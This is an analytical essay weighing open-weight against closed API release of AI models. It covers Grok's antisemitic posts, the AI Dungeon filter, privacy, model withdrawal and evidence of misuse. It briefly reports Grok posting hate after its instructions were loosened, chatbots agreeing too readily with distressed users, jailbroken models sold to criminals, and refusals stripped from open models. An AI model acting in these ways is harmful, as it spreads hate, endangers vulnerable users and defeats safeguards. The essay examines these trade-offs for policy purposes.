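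On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on X, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text and removed an instruction that had encouraged "politically incorrect" claims. On July 12 it apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model. The change, which had been live for 16 hours, had added instructions such as telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Because the fault was in this software rather than in the weights, xAI could fix it without retraining the model.

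xAI could delete the posts because it also owned X. Closed weights had little to do with it. A company running an open model on its own website could have changed the instructions and deleted the posts just as fast. A provider of a closed model whose customer posted the same text on someone else's website could have banned the customer, but the posts would have stayed up until that website removed them. Central control also caused the problem in the first place, since a single change altered Grok's replies to everyone on the site.

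In his talk, Casper mentions a compromise called split deployment, in which a developer publishes most of a model but keeps some of its layers on its own servers. Nobody could run the complete model without connecting to those servers, so the developer could still withdraw it. Researchers have not yet made this approach secure, efficient and competitive. Users would also lose much of the benefit of downloading a model, because they couldn't run it offline or keep using it after the developer stopped supporting it.

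### AI Dungeon and the cost of a provider's rules

The rules that let a provider stop abuse can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. AI Dungeon is a text game in which a model continues the player's story. Its maker, Latitude, launched it in 2019 with GPT-2, whose weights were public. In 2020 Latitude added the much stronger GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. In April 2021 OpenAI discovered that some players were generating sexual stories about children and told Latitude to act at once. Latitude began testing a filter later that month.

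The filter made obvious mistakes. Wired reported in May that players had complained of warnings when they mentioned an "8-year-old laptop." Latitude also said its staff might read stories that the filter flagged, including private ones. Some players cancelled their subscriptions. In June a new service, NovelAI, opened with storytelling models that it had fine-tuned from EleutherAI's open models, and it advertised encrypted stories. Other players used KoboldAI, a free program for running open models at home. OpenAI's demand came first, then the filter, then the move to open models. Nobody seems to have counted how many people moved.

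OpenAI was right to demand action, since few customers would defend the stories it had found. But a better filter could have served the same purpose with far fewer false alarms, and Latitude could have tested it on ordinary stories before using it on paying customers. Players had no say in OpenAI's rules and no contract with OpenAI that would let them complain, but they could switch to open models. The players OpenAI wanted to stop could switch too, and a player running KoboldAI at home had no moderator.

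This trade-off recurs whenever a closed provider tightens its rules, as Hugging Face found when defending itself against attackers. A provider can reduce the burden by letting vetted customers apply for fewer restrictions. That helps a hospital's security team more than a novelist, who has no employer to vouch for the project.

### Privacy and continuity

Someone who runs a downloaded model can keep every prompt on their own machine. An API customer has to rely on the provider's promises about how it handles prompts, and a court can override those promises. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. The order exempted some business customers, and OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

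The privacy of a locally run model depends on how secure the machine is. A small clinic with an outdated server may protect its patients' records worse than a large provider would. The person typing is also often not the one running the model, and whoever runs it can still see what they type. Airbnb can keep its guests' messages from Alibaba by running Qwen itself, but Airbnb still receives them.

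An API customer can also lose a model or find that it has changed. OpenAI expected the effects of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it did not announce the update. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many people objected that it restored the older model for paying users within days. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost two models because of a US export order that was not aimed at most of them. A business that has tested a downloaded model can keep using that exact version for years, but it also keeps the model's faults and has to find them itself.

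For a vulnerable person, continued access to the same model can be dangerous as well as comforting. Some of the people who asked for GPT-4o back had become attached to it. Suddenly withdrawing a model may distress such users, but a provider that can never withdraw it has no remedy when the model encourages a user to hurt themselves.

### What researchers can study

With open weights, researchers can examine a model's internal numbers, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a release that let independent safety researchers work on a model close to the frontier. Arditi's discovery about refusal and the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* also depended on access to weights. A researcher with only an API can study the model's answers, as Concordia did. But the provider may change the model before anyone repeats the test, and may close the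 account of someone who sends hundreds of harmful prompts.

A provider can give selected outsiders deeper access but insist on approving what they publish, as OpenAI did with METR. Open weights remove that veto. Özcan and colleagues add that open weights give startups, educators and governments tools they couldn't otherwise use, and Casper argues that open weights spread power more widely. These benefits are harder to measure than a break-in, and people debating particular releases can easily undervalue them.

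Researchers know much less about how people use open models. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because it had the logs. Nobody has equivalent logs for gpt-oss, so although researchers can inspect its weights, they cannot find out how many people have used it to write malware or to talk about suicide.

### Evidence of real misuse

Attackers use both open models and API access. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using programs that direct AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. Security professionals had originally built these programs for authorised testing. The NCSC said the attacks cost little largely because attackers could combine the programs with "cheap,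 capable open models or illegal API resellers."

The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. But the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of it. For now, these programs seem mainly to have made ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

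Martin's account doesn't separate open models from resold access, and neither do other sources. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell jailbroken models, custom models and hacking services that use AI. Buyers of these services may not know which model they use. Even when investigators can name an open model, as they did after the South Korean bank break-ins, the attacker could have used it through a hosted service instead of downloading it.

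The published cases probably overstate closed models' share of misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid its monitoring. Sophos, a security company, says AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data defenders collect. In one unusual case, it could prove that attackers had used AI because they had left their development tools on a device Sophos could examine.

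The clearest evidence that offenders value the lack of oversight concerns images. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material online. It found that offenders prefer open models for making such images because the models run offline, where there are few opportunities to moderate or detect the output. The same could be true of text, but nobody has shown this on a similar scale.

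### Where the gap is large and where it is small

The gap in protection between open and closed release is probably largest for biological and chemical weapons. Few people can already do this work, a provider has time to notice a long series of suspicious questions, and Concordia's guardrails helped most with biological risks. Once users can download the weights, the provider's protections are gone, and any that remain must come from the training data or a decision not to publish.

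For cyberattacks, the gap between open weights and API access is smaller than it looks, because criminals can also use closed models through stolen or resold access. The gap still matters because a provider can cancel a key, ban a group, warn the group's victims, and make an attack that needs thousands of requests slow and expensive. These measures help most while the closed model is clearly stronger than anything people can download, since a banned attacker will otherwise switch to an open model.

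The difference between open weights and API access is small for hate speech that someone deliberately requests. Almost any model can write it once its refusals are removed, and the website where it appears can usually do more to limit the harm than the developer can. A closed model can also put such text in front of a very large audience without anyone removing its safeguards, as Grok did.

The outcome for users in distress depends mainly on the company running the app. OpenAI, using a closed model, and Chai, using an open one, both gave people chatbots that agreed with them too readily, and both could change their apps for everyone. Repairs to an open model spread more slowly, and a person running a model alone at home has nobody to notice that something is wrong.

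These judgements rest on thin evidence. No public study compares how often people misuse open and closed models of similar ability, or follows what banned users do next. It is also unclear how many companies that run open models install any filter. Investigators could begin to fill the gap by recording, for each AI-assisted attack, which model the attacker used, whether it ran from a download or through an API, and whether someone had altered it. Without those records, nobody can say how many of the attacks in the autumn of 2026 depended on open weights.
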